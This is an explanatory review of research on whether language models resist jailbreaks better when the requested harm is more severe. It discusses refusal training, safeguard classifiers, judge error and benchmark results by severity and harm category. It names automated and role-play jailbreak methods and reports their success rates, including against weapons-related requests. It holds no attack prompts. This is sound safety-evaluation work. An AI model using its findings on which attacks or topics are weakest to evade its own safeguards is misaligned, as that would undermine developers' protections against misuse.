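# Does robustness to jailbreaks scale with the severity of the requested harm?

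## What it means for robustness to rise with severity

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text, and some of what they learn could help people do harm. Developers therefore train them to refuse certain requests, from help with insults and petty fraud to help with chemical and biological weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt, or series of prompts, designed to make a model give help it would normally refuse.

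If robustness rises with severity, a jailbreak that gets a model to write a defamatory letter may fail when someone uses it to ask about a pathogen. Researchers often test jailbreaks with mild requests, which they can publish without much risk. These tests overstate the danger of catastrophic misuse if models under jailbreaks refuse grave requests far more reliably than mild ones, and understate it if they refuse them less reliably.

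### How systems refuse, and how researchers count failures

Refusal training changes the model itself. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, describes the common method, in which people rate the model's answers and further training steers the model towards the kind they rated highly. In adversarial training, developers also write their own attacks and train the model to refuse them. A safeguard classifier is a separate model or probe that screens prompts or answers and blocks the ones it flags. Developers stack these defences so that one layer may catch what another misses. Even so, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that works across many harmful requests, for every system the institute had tested by late 2025.

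It matters whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate classifier, because developers may build a classifier for one grave topic and rely on refusal training for the rest. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested an OpenAI model before its launch (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With the biology classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused a set of requests about evading screening. With full production safeguards, it refused them all. (OpenAI later supplied an updated variant that also refused every request.) Anyone who had tested only the production system could have attributed the early variant's refusals to the model when they came from the classifiers.

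The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of jailbroken requests that receive a harmful answer. The baseline unsafe rate is the same share for requests made without a jailbreak. Both depend on a judge, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. The choice of judge can outweigh every other factor. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 requests each. A judge that checked only for the absence of stock refusal phrases counted a translation-based attack as successful in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%). A judge that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing counted four successes (2.7%). On one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers the researchers inspected had only translated the request back into English, which avoids a refusal but provides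 no help.

Judges also make plain mistakes, and these can manufacture a difference between two groups of requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic. If a judge catches a share *t* of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe ones, a true rate *a* shows up on average as

measured rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

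Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is 10% for both mild and grave requests, and the judge catches 90% of them in each group. If it also wrongly flags 5% of safe answers about mild topics and 20% of safe answers about alarming ones, the measured rates are 13.5% and 27%. The measured rate doubles even though the true rate is the same. Errors of this size do occur. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that its panel of judge models missed 16.4% of harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones.

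Measured robustness also depends on the number of attempts. Many studies count a request as broken if any of several attempts works, so they don't measure the chance that a single attempt works. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, puts the chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra in one attempt at 1.4% for chemical misuse. If every attempt independently had that chance, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about half the time.

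### Three questions that tend to run together

"Robustness rises with severity" may mean that, when no jailbreak is used, models refuse requests for severe harm more often than requests for mild harm. It may also mean that refusals of severe requests are harder to overcome with a jailbreak. A related claim is that test results on mild requests predict results on severe ones. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false.

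The gap between refusing a harmful request and resisting an attack comes partly from how models generate text. A model assigns probabilities to many possible continuations and usually samples from them, so a refusal is only one of several responses it could have given. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) bases its measurements on this point, arguing that a safe answer can coexist with a substantial probability of a harmful one. Nguyen and colleagues found the same when they repeated their requests. Llama 2, an old and fairly cautious model, gave no harmful answer to any of their 50 plain requests when they asked once. When they asked each one 100 times with the same wording, the stricter judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. A low rate of harmful answers to plain requests is therefore weak evidence of robustness under attack. In the MLCommons results, some of the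 categories with the best refusal rates before an attack had the largest declines under attack.

A proxy request is a milder or harmless request that evaluators use in place of a dangerous one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares such tests to surrogate endpoints in medicine, where a trial measures a convenient stand-in for the outcome that matters. The stand-in supports a claim about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population of interest. Even if rates on mild requests are far from those on grave ones, mild tests remain useful for ranking systems as long as the system that does better on mild requests also does better on grave ones. A classifier that covers only biology would make the ranking unreliable, because mild requests don't test it.

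Testing with grave requests directly does not remove the difficulty, since grave failures may be rare. Kaur calculates how much evidence a clean result provides. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the odds that the true failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14, but the odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3.

### Severity and harm category

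Severity is how much damage would follow if somebody used the requested help successfully. Harm category is the kind of harm, such as fraud, hate or biological weapons. Most published results are reported by category. One category can hold both mild and grave requests, so these results can't be read as a severity scale with weapons at the top. For example, SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts sorted into three tiers, and an average over all 542 would not describe any one tier. The top tier covers the narrow topics that could lead to catastrophe, the middle tier covers risky research that verified scientists should be able to discuss, and the lowest covers benign or borderline biology that everyone should benefit from.

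Some prompts labeled harmful are harmless. In one widely used set, Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps listed under adult content. Of ten prompts under political activities, they judged that one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were fine. A high failure rate in such a category is therefore weak evidence about a model's safety.

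Severity also needs to be separated from the quality of the answer. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, scores the severity of the potential harm from 1 to 10, and separately scores how fully the answer complies and how detailed it is. The paper's stated reason is that a single average can hide rare, high-impact failures. With one combined score, a vague answer about a grave topic could get the same score as a complete answer about a trivial one.

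### What changes along with severity

Even if severity is measured carefully, severe requests differ from mild ones in other ways, and several of these differences could be mistaken for an effect of severity.

Robustness may rise with severity because harmful intent is easier to recognise in severe requests. A plain request for help with a mass-casualty weapon leaves little room for an innocent reading, while a harsh letter to somebody's employer could be a smear or a fair complaint. A model that responded to recognisable intent, without weighing the stakes, would still refuse the weapon request more often. That difference might disappear under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks work by presenting a request in a form that systems no longer recognise.

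Robustness may also depend on whether the requested content is dual-use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses. The UK AI Security Institute notes that misuse with few benign applications may be easier to defend against, since the developer can block it without turning away legitimate users. But whether a request has legitimate uses does not closely follow how severe the harm is. Requests about dangerous biology can overlap with research that scientists need to do, and a much less destructive request may have no legitimate purpose.

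Robustness may also rise with severity because developers included more refusal training examples for the topics they fear most. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) sorted 520 harmful requests into nine categories and attacked Llama 2 with them. The model resisted better in categories involving direct threats to human life, and the paper suggests that safety training may make models more robust in some categories than in others. The result is equally consistent with real sensitivity to severity and with more training examples for those categories.

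Robustness may also rise with severity because developers invest more in preventing some severe harms. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (Davies, 2025), the same model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones. Davies attributes the difference to companies' dedicated investment in preventing a subset of misuse. The source of the protection hardly matters to someone worried only about those biological requests, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to generalise, because the protection may cover only the topics developers invested in. An equally severe topic outside that subset could be as easy to jailbreak as a mild one.

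The last complication is that severe requests often call for expert knowledge, so a model may comply and get everything wrong. A judge that checks only for refusal will count this as a successful jailbreak, but one that checks substance will count it as a failure, and the model will look robust when it only lacked the knowledge. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) reports that widely used judging methods based on GPT-4 overestimate attack success by 27% on average, and proposes scoring accuracy and substance instead. Stricter scoring is better for estimating danger, but readers may take the score as a measure of willingness when it also reflects capability, and the effect of capability changes as models learn more.

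Researchers can hold some of these factors constant, for instance by writing mild and severe versions of a request that share a topic and stated intent. Coverage and spending are harder for outsiders to control for because developers seldom disclose them in enough detail.

### Four measures of "harder to dislodge"

A study that solves these problems must still choose among at least four definitions of a more robust refusal.

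The unsafe rate under attack is the share of jailbroken requests that receive a harmful answer. The resilience gap is that rate minus the baseline unsafe rate, in percentage points. The change in odds is the odds of a harmful answer under attack divided by the odds without an attack, where the odds for a rate *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*). Attacker effort is the number of attempts, or the hours, money or computation, that an attacker needs to succeed.

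*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea of effort from computer security, where engineers rate a system by its work factor, the computation an adversary needs to breach it. In the paper's example, two models are asked to defame a public figure. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth, but a test that allows ten attempts scores both as 100% unsafe.

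An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. Mild requests get unsafe responses 20% of the time in plain form and 40% of the time under a single attack attempt, while grave requests go from 1% to 25%. To estimate effort, we can assume that repeated attempts are independent and that all requests within a group are equally hard to break.

| Measure | Mild requests | Grave requests | Which look more robust |
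|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate under attack | 40% | 25% | Grave |
| Resilience gap | 20 points | 24 points | Mild |
| Change in odds | 2.7-fold | 33-fold | Mild |
| Attempts for a 95% chance of success | 6 | 11 | Grave |

The odds of compliance rise from 0.25 to 0.67 for mild requests and from about 0.01 to 0.33 for grave ones. All four rows are calculated from the same four percentages, but two indicate that robustness rises with severity and two indicate that it doesn't. Another reasonable calculation, the share of refusals lost, gives nearly equal results. Mild requests went from 80 refusals in every 100 to 60, a loss of 25%, and grave requests went from 99 to 75, a loss of 24%. By this measure, the jailbreak removes about the same share of refusals in both groups, and the drop is larger for grave requests because more of them were refused to begin with.

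Each measure has a weakness. The gap in percentage points is limited for a group that starts with a high rate, because that rate has less room to rise. The increase in odds is very sensitive to small changes in a starting rate near zero. If the plain grave requests had produced two harmful answers in 100 instead of one, the 33-fold increase would shrink to 16-fold, while the gap would change by only one point. The effort figures assume that the requests are equally hard to break. But a rate of 25% could also mean that a quarter of the grave requests succeed every time and the rest never do, in which case further attempts would not help the attacker.

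The choice of measure should depend on the purpose. A researcher studying what a jailbreak does to refusal training needs the gap or the odds, since both account for where each group started. For catastrophic misuse, the level and the effort are more informative, because an attacker who wants one complete answer does not care how often the model refused before the attack.

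## Experiments that grade requests by severity

The most direct way to test whether robustness rises with severity is to send the same model requests at several levels of severity and compare how often it gives a harmful answer at each level. Few researchers have done this, and most of them sent only requests without jailbreaks. Their results support the idea that models refuse severe requests more often. There is much less evidence on jailbreaks.

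### Eight levels of severity on one model

*HarmLevelBench* (Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024) contains 56 questions, covering seven harmful topics at eight levels of severity. Every question begins with "How to", to minimize differences in wording between levels. The questions range from leaving a restaurant without paying to building an explosive. The researchers sent them to Vicuna 13B, an open model from 2023, first as plain requests and then with six kinds of jailbreak. The table gives some of the success rates under three ways of scoring the same answers. PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG are automated attacks.

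| Condition | Success, human scoring | Full compliance, GPT judge | At least partial compliance, GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 33.9% | 30.4% | 96.4% |
| Role-play | 69.6% | 51.8% | 94.6% |
| PAIR | 94.6% | 60.7% | 98.2% |
| GCG | 92.9% | 41.1% | 91.1% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 23.2% | 91.1% |

Severe questions succeeded less often than milder ones when asked with no jailbreak, or with a simple or moderately complex one. Severity made almost no difference with the most complex jailbreaks.

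The second result is almost inevitable. By human scoring, AutoDAN succeeded on all 56 questions, so its success rate was the same at every severity level. PAIR failed on only three questions and GCG on four, too few to reveal a pattern across eight levels.

Tests on compressed copies of the model suggest that this ceiling matters. Compression stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. GCG's success rate fell to 66.1% on one compressed copy, low enough for differences between severity levels to show. Belkhiter and colleagues report that each type of attack succeeded less often on that copy as severity rose. They found a similar decline when they reused attacks written for the original model. Compression may have changed the model in other ways, but the simplest reading is that severity still offered some protection wherever the attack was not already succeeding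 on nearly every request.

The resilience gap is less reassuring. On the original Vicuna model, plain requests succeeded less often when they were severe, but AutoDAN succeeded every time at every severity level. The attack therefore raised the success rate more for severe questions than for mild ones.

When the GPT judge required full compliance, AutoDAN succeeded less often than using no jailbreak (23.2% against 30.4%). The finding that severity hardly matters under complex attacks therefore applies to whether the model answered, and is weak evidence about whether the answer was complete enough to be useful.

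Results from one old model can show that a severity effect is possible, even in a system so weakly protected that it answered a third of harmful questions with no jailbreak, but not how large the effect is in current models. The samples are also small. Each level has seven questions, so a single answer moves its success rate by 14 percentage points, and if three of the seven succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 75%. The levels also rank questions only within a topic, so a level-five question about theft may not be as harmful as a level-five question about explosives.

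### Plain requests to newer models

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), a Microsoft study, provides the clearest evidence on newer models. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 short prompts about hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm at four severity levels: safe, low, medium and high. The researchers sent 961 of the prompts to GPT-5.1 and 289 to GPT-4, with content filters switched off. Annotators then labelled each answer on the same scale, without reference to the prompt's label. The paper describes no jailbreaks.

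Overall, 61% of answers were less severe than the prompt, 36% were equally severe and 3% were more severe. Most of the equally severe answers (364 of 447) were safe answers to safe prompts. Of the 854 harmful prompts, 763 (89.3%) got a less severe answer.

The published totals also bound the results for each level. Only seven answers in the whole study reached the high level, so severity must have fallen for at least 337 of the 344 high prompts (98%). It fell for at most 188 of the 236 low prompts (80%). This comparison favours the high prompts, because an answer to a high prompt can drop one or two levels and still be harmful, while an answer to a low prompt counts as a drop only if it is completely safe.

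A fairer comparison counts answers that were harmful at any level. By that measure, the models were at least twice as likely to give a harmful answer to a low-severity prompt as to a medium or high one. The totals are enough to show this. Ninety-one harmful prompts got an answer at least as severe as the prompt, but only 43 answers to harmful prompts reached the medium or high level. So at most 43 of the 91 prompts were medium or high, and at least 48 were low. At least 20% of low prompts therefore got a harmful answer. That leaves at most 61 harmful answers for the 618 medium and high prompts, or 10%.

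The mix of topics doesn't explain this difference. Sexual prompts got harmful answers most often (24.9%), and more than half of those prompts were high-severity. Hate prompts got harmful answers least often (7.3%), and more of those prompts were low-severity than high-severity. If anything, this mix should have raised the rate of harmful answers to high-severity prompts.

A bigger problem is that severity in this study mostly means how explicit or hateful the text is, not how much damage the requested help could do. One high-severity prompt is an insult aimed at the chatbot and contains no request. In another case, a user mentioned bondage equipment and GPT-5.1 replied with safety advice, which the annotators scored as more severe than the prompt. Many low-severity prompts are nearly innocent, and a model may have good reason to engage with them. The study also has no prompts specifically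 about weapons or cyberattacks, so it can't show whether the trend continues up to catastrophic harm.

Hu and colleagues repeated the exercise with 600 public prompts and six models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, and had a model assign the labels. Severity fell for 86.6% of harmful prompts, close to the original figure. Across models, the share ranged from 79.3% for Grok 4 to 93.3% for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

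*SafeRBench* (2025) covered a wider range of topics and had more mixed results. Gao, Yu and colleagues sent 1,128 harmful queries at three risk levels to 19 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. As the risk level rose, the models devoted more of their reasoning to flagging violations and finding safe alternatives, and their answers became harder to put into practice. But the share of answers in the top risk category also rose.

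The share of top-risk answers can rise with the risk of the query even though models refuse more. Suppose that models answer 60% of low-risk queries and 40% of high-risk ones. The high-risk queries can still produce more top-risk answers, because their answers often belong in that category and answers to low-risk queries rarely do. Differences between models may add to the effect. The smallest DeepSeek-R1 model gave no explicit refusal in 99% of its answers, compared with 30% for the most cautious Qwen3 model. If cautious models become more cautious as risk rises while permissive ones keep answering, the combined results will shift towards both extremes.

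For catastrophic misuse, this split matters more than the average. A system that refuses most requests for severe harm may still give severely harmful answers more often to those requests than to mild ones, because mild requests seldom lead to such answers.

### Severity and the likelihood of harm

Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, argue that severity alone is a poor guide to risk, because some severe harms are very hard to carry out. Their metric weights severity by the chance that somebody carries out the harm after getting the answer:

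expected harm = severity × likelihood of execution

Nobody can observe that likelihood directly, so the paper infers it from how difficult the act would be for a bad actor (execution cost). Language models rate both severity and execution cost from 1 to 5, with 0 for harmless requests.

| Level | Severity | Execution cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor deception or privacy concerns | Basic internet skills at most |
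| 2 | Harassment, hate speech, common scams | Some technical knowledge |
| 3 | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks | Solid technical expertise |
| 4 | Help that strengthens a state's weapons programme | Advanced skills and significant resources |
| 5 | Threats to civilisation or the species | World-class expertise and extensive resources |

Chen and colleagues report that models refuse requests more strongly when the harm would cost more to carry out. They call this "inverse risk calibration" and treat it as a failure, because costlier harms are less likely to happen.

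The pattern may be mostly an effect of severity, because severity and execution cost tend to rise together. Developing a biological weapon, for example, has the highest execution cost and a severity of at least 3, while a threatening message is low on both. A model that responded only to severity would therefore refuse high-cost requests more often. The paper's analysis of a model's internal states supports this explanation, since it found a signal for severity and no clear one for cost. Comparing requests of equal severity but different cost would show whether cost has an effect of its own, provided that the labels were accurate.

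Whether the pattern is a failure also depends on how much harm each severity level represents. For example, a level 2 scam might have a 50% chance of execution and a level 5 threat to civilisation a 1% chance. Multiplying level by probability gives 1 for the scam and 0.05 for the threat, so the scam looks 20 times worse. If each level is instead ten times as damaging as the one below it, with level 1 set at 10, the products are 50 and 1,000, and the threat is 20 times worse. The second assumption seems closer to the truth, because a threat to civilisation is surely more than two and a half times as bad as a scam.

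The metric also leaves out how much the model's answer increases the likelihood of harm, which is what matters for a refusal. Anyone can write a threatening message without help, so refusing to write one prevents little, however likely the threat is. For a highly damaging act, the attacker may lack the expert help that the model would provide. The increase could therefore be larger for difficult acts than for easy ones.

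Chen and colleagues rightly note that most of the harmful prompts people actually send ask for less severe harms, and that many small harms can add up to a large one. A developer could reasonably conclude from this that everyday fraud and harassment deserve more attention, but not that models refuse catastrophic requests too often.

### Problems in assigning severity

All of these experiments depend on a person or model to judge how severe each request is. A common problem is that the labels also reflect factors other than severity. Under the labelling instructions in *Expected Harm*, the model must focus on potential damage, but also consider how much expertise the act requires, how easy the information is to find elsewhere and whether the harm is feasible. These factors largely concern how hard the act is to carry out, so the severity label already includes some of the quantity that the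 paper then multiplies it by. The model must also choose the higher level when in doubt.

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades the severity of answers instead of requests, and deliberately combines severity with likelihood. Its top level covers any answer that could lead to severe harm in the worst case, however unlikely, and also answers where moderate harm is likely. This scale is useful for judging the total risk from a system, but it can't separate unlikely severe harm from likely moderate harm. The paper finds that the unsafe answers of models trained to give whatever help is safe are less severe than those of models trained mainly to refuse. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) scores severity and likelihood on separate seven-point scales. The likelihood score depends on the user, since advice to take on debt is more dangerous for a person with no income.

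Model-generated labels are also imprecise. For *Expected Harm*, people labelled the execution cost of 115 prompts, and the chosen model matched their labels exactly for 68% of the prompts and came within one level for 96%. The paper reports no such check for severity. Hu and colleagues tested model graders against their human labels and found that the middle of the scale was hardest to grade. DeepSeek V3.1 correctly identified 76% of high-severity hate prompts but only 53% of medium ones.

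Comparing two requests seems easier than placing one on a scale. When Gao and colleagues asked people to rank pairs of queries by risk, the rankings agreed with the model's in 97.7% of cases. *ManagerBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose harmful options to meet business goals, also found that models' comparisons of harm broadly matched people's. Many of those models still chose the harmful option, so recognising severity doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it.

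People don't always agree with each other either. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected 100 human ratings for each of 150 prompts, with an emphasis on borderline cases, and treats the disagreement as information instead of averaging it away. *GrandGuard* (2026), a benchmark of risks to elderly users, asked 60 people to rate types of risk from 1 to 7 and wrote more prompts for the types they rated as worse. Its severity scores are therefore based on public opinion, but they apply to types of risk, not individual requests.

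Random labelling errors usually make the effect of severity look smaller than it is. Suppose models answer 30% of mild requests and 10% of severe ones, and a fifth of the requests in each of two groups of equal size are mislabelled. The measured rates would be 26% and 14%, a difference of 12 points instead of 20. Errors can also make the effect look larger when the same model grades the requests and answers them, because it will tend to refuse the ones it graded as severe, whether or not the grades were right.

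What counts as a successful jailbreak can also change as severity rises. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that harassing text may itself be the harm, whereas help with a harmful activity may need to be correct and usable before it counts. A scale that runs from insults to weapons includes both kinds of request. If a judge requires only offensive words for the insults but working instructions for the weapons, the success rate will fall with severity even if the model is equally willing to comply at every level.

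### Graded requests under attack

Among tests of newer models, the medical benchmark *CARES* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to combining graded severity with jailbreaks. It contains about 18,000 prompts at four levels, from harmless (0) to highly harmful (3). Each request appears in a plain version and with three kinds of disguise. The 26 models tested, including o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did markedly worse on disguised prompts.

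They also did worst at levels 0 and 3. The researchers suggest that the disguises make harmful requests look safer and harmless requests look more suspicious. However, the result at level 3 doesn't necessarily show that robustness falls when harm is most severe, because their Safety Score becomes stricter as severity rises. A cautious answer that stops short of refusing earns full marks at level 1, half marks at level 2 and nothing at level 3. A model that refuses 50% of requests, answers 30% cautiously and complies with 20% at every harmful level would therefore score 0.80 at level 1, 0.65 at level 2 and 0.50 at level 3.

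The levels are also debatable. One of the benchmark's sample sets puts pressuring a patient into off-the-books surgery at level 2 and overbilling insurers at level 3. The top level covers harm to institutions and society, so a request can rank higher than another even if it puts fewer people in physical danger.

A more useful comparison would show how much each disguise raises compliance at each severity level. *CARES* groups levels 1 to 3 together as "harmful" when it compares plain and disguised prompts, so it can't show whether jailbreaks work better on mild or severe requests. *HarmLevelBench* is the only one of these experiments to report success by severity for each jailbreak separately, but it used seven questions per level and a 2023 model, Vicuna. The evidence that models refuse severe plain requests more often comes from several newer models, but the evidence that severity also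 protects against jailbreaks comes mainly from Vicuna, where the protection disappeared once an attack was strong enough to succeed on almost every question.

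## Benchmarks that compare harm categories under attack

Few experiments grade requests by severity, but several benchmarks compare categories of harm, using newer models and many more requests. A category is only a rough guide to severity. Still, if models resist jailbreaks better when the requested harm is more severe, then under attack they should keep refusing requests about weapons or killing more often than requests about copyright or insults. The most detailed recent comparison found a large difference of this kind for plain requests and a small one under attack.

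### Large differences before an attack, small ones after it

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, built its benchmark to compare the same requests with and without a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues chose 24 requests in each of 11 harm categories and sent them to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They then rewrote each request using 12 published jailbreak techniques and sent the new versions. They left one technique out of the analysis because of a problem with the judge. The table lists the categories from the lowest baseline unsafe rate to the highest.

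| Harm category | Unsafe rate, plain requests | Unsafe rate under attack | Resilience gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 |
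| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| Overall | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The highest unsafe rate in any category is 13 times the lowest for plain requests, but only 1.5 times the lowest under attack. If we treat violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons and child sexual exploitation as the gravest categories, their unsafe rate averages 3.5% for plain requests, compared with 13.9% for the other eight. Under attack, the averages are 16.4% and 19.5%. The gravest categories still have the lower average, but the gap shrinks from about 10 percentage points to about 3.

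The weapons category, which matters most for catastrophic misuse, retains very little robustness under attack. Its rate under attack is 0.8 points below the overall average, in the middle of the 11 categories.

Violent crimes and weapons also have the two largest gaps, and the contrast with milder categories is even greater in odds:

- For violent crimes, the odds of an unsafe answer rose from 0.016 to 0.20, a 12.6-fold increase.
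- For weapons, they rose from 0.038 to 0.22, a 5.7-fold increase.
- For hate, they rose from 0.22 to 0.28, a 1.3-fold increase.

Baselines explain little of the difference here, although Maple and colleagues correctly caution that a category with a high baseline has less room to rise. The rate for hate could have risen by 82 points and the rate for violent crimes by 98, so both had plenty of room. The jailbreaks also eliminated a larger share of the safe answers about violent crimes and weapons (about 15%) than of those about hate (5%).

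The rates converged partly because the rate for sexual content, at the other end of the table, fell. Some jailbreaks disguise a request so heavily that a model may not understand it, and a confused answer is usually harmless. Such a disguise can lower the unsafe rate in a category where models often comply with plain requests, but it can't lower the rate much where they nearly always refuse, because that rate is already close to zero.

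The averages also combine strong and weak attacks, though a real attacker would choose the stronger ones. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, attacks that wrap the request in a structured format 32.8%, and several other types only 12% to 15%. MLCommons hasn't published results for each type of attack within each category, so outsiders can't check whether the grave categories keep their remaining advantage under the strongest attacks.

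The judge scores whether an answer treats the harmful act as acceptable and, separately, whether it gives information that would materially help someone carry it out. In most categories, a top score on either scale makes the answer unsafe, so an answer that goes along with a weapons request can count as unsafe even if it contains nothing usable. The 17.85% for weapons therefore measures how often the models' refusals failed, and the share of answers that would help someone build a weapon is probably lower.

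### Small counts, screened requests and a fallible judge

Each baseline rate is based on 192 answers, 24 from each of eight models. Three answers were unsafe for violent crimes (1.56%) and seven for weapons (3.65%). If three more baseline answers about violent crimes had been unsafe, the odds would have increased 6.2-fold under attack instead of 12.6-fold, although the rate would still have risen by 13.5 percentage points.

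Chance alone can't explain the rise under attack. If the 192 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the violent crimes baseline would run from about 0.5% to 4.5%, far below the 16.67% rate under attack. The true uncertainty is greater, because the answers come from only 24 requests and eight models. The data show that the rate rose sharply, but not that protection fell more for violent crimes than for weapons.

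The choice of requests is a more serious problem. Maple and colleagues sent about 12,000 prompts to 12 models and kept those that received an unsafe answer from at least two. They ranked these by how many models had answered safely and kept the top 75 in each category. Two reviewers picked the final 24, favouring short, direct requests that were easy to rewrite.

This procedure selects requests that most models refuse and a few answer, which is sensible for a benchmark meant to measure change. But it discards every request that all 12 models refused, and these may include the most harmful ones. The remaining weapons requests could be milder or more ambiguous than weapons requests in general. The categories may also look more alike than they would in a random sample, because every request had to meet the same standard.

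The screening results are also hard to reconcile with the baselines. Every request had drawn answers judged unsafe from at least two of 12 models, a rate of 17% or more, yet the models in the benchmark gave unsafe answers to only 1.56% of plain requests about violent crimes. The screening models may have been less cautious. Some of the unsafe verdicts may also have been mistakes, because the researchers used the benchmark's own judge for the screening. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers, about 12% of the requests that all 12 models handled safely would still pass the screen. Nearly every model would refuse these requests, so including them would lower the baseline.

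The judge's errors also affect the main results. Its rates of 16.4% for missed harmful answers and 37.9% for wrongly flagged safe ones come from a validation sample. To correct for such errors, researchers often rearrange the formula for the measured rate:

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

Here *t*, the share of harmful answers the judge catches, is 83.6%, and *f*, the share of safe answers it wrongly flags, is 37.9%. For the overall rate under attack, the correction gives

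(18.65 − 37.9) / (83.6 − 37.9) = −0.42,

or −42%, which is impossible. A judge that wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers would report an unsafe rate of about 37.9% even if every answer were safe, and the benchmark's rates are far below that. The error rates from the validation sample therefore can't apply to the benchmark as a whole.

A likely reason is that the validation sample, 859 answers to jailbroken versions of 15 requests, was harder to judge. If it had a smaller share of clear refusals, which are easy to recognise, than the full benchmark, the judge would have raised more false alarms. The human labels are also a weak standard. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers and agreed well on whether each was unsafe (0.88 on the paper's measure of agreement), but less well on the underlying scores (0.54 and 0.63). One person labelled the rest.

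Because the correction failed, the judge's real error rates are unknown, and they could change how the table should be read. Suppose the judge caught 83.6% of harmful answers under attack and wrongly flagged 14% of safe ones. True harmful-answer rates of 1% and 12% would then appear as 14.7% and 22.4%, almost exactly the range across the 11 categories, so the true rates could differ twelvefold. If the judge caught the same share of harmful answers but flagged no safe ones, the true rates would run from 17.7% to 27.1%, and the categories would be similar.

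False alarms could inflate the gaps too. The judge flagged only three answers to plain requests about violent crimes, so it made at most three false alarms there. Maple and colleagues say answers to jailbroken requests are harder to judge. If the judge made more false alarms on those answers, some of the 15-point gap would be error. Estimating how much would require human labels for plain and jailbroken answers in each category.

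The averages also hide large differences between models. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, which alone would produce an overall gap of 7.9 points across all eight models. The actual overall gap was 7.57, so the five larger models, taken together, gave unsafe answers no more often under attack than before. Three of them (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. The researchers also used one of the smaller models, Qwen 2.5 7B, to help choose their attack settings, which may have made its gap larger.

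The weapons gap may come from the same few models. If the larger models didn't change on weapons requests, the smaller models' rate must have risen by about 38 points to produce the average of 14.2. MLCommons is withholding each model's results by category until it can publish margins of error with them. For now, the table is good evidence that, under attack, some models lose most of their extra caution about grave topics, but weak evidence that the strongest models do.

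### Where grave categories stay harder to break

The gap in robustness between grave and milder requests is much larger in an older model, the smallest version of Llama 2. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* examines how a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, affects that model's robustness. Its comparison of harm categories took 520 requests from AdvBench, a widely used test set. The researchers ran one automated attack under the default condition and under five system prompts that gave the model a personality. They counted a request as blocked only if the attack failed in all six conditions.

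Under attack, the model blocked 67% of requests about terrorism and 60% of those about child endangerment, but only 12% of those about malicious software. Plain requests never succeeded in the paper's experiments, so the unsafe rate under attack and the resilience gap are effectively the same, and the grave categories were more robust by both measures. In the MLCommons results, the grave categories had slightly better unsafe rates but mostly worse resilience gaps.

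The sample sizes are very uneven, with 12 requests about terrorism, 10 about child endangerment and 162 about malicious software. The 67% for terrorism is eight of 12 requests, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 86%. The interval for malicious software is about 8% to 18%, so the difference is too large for small samples alone to explain.

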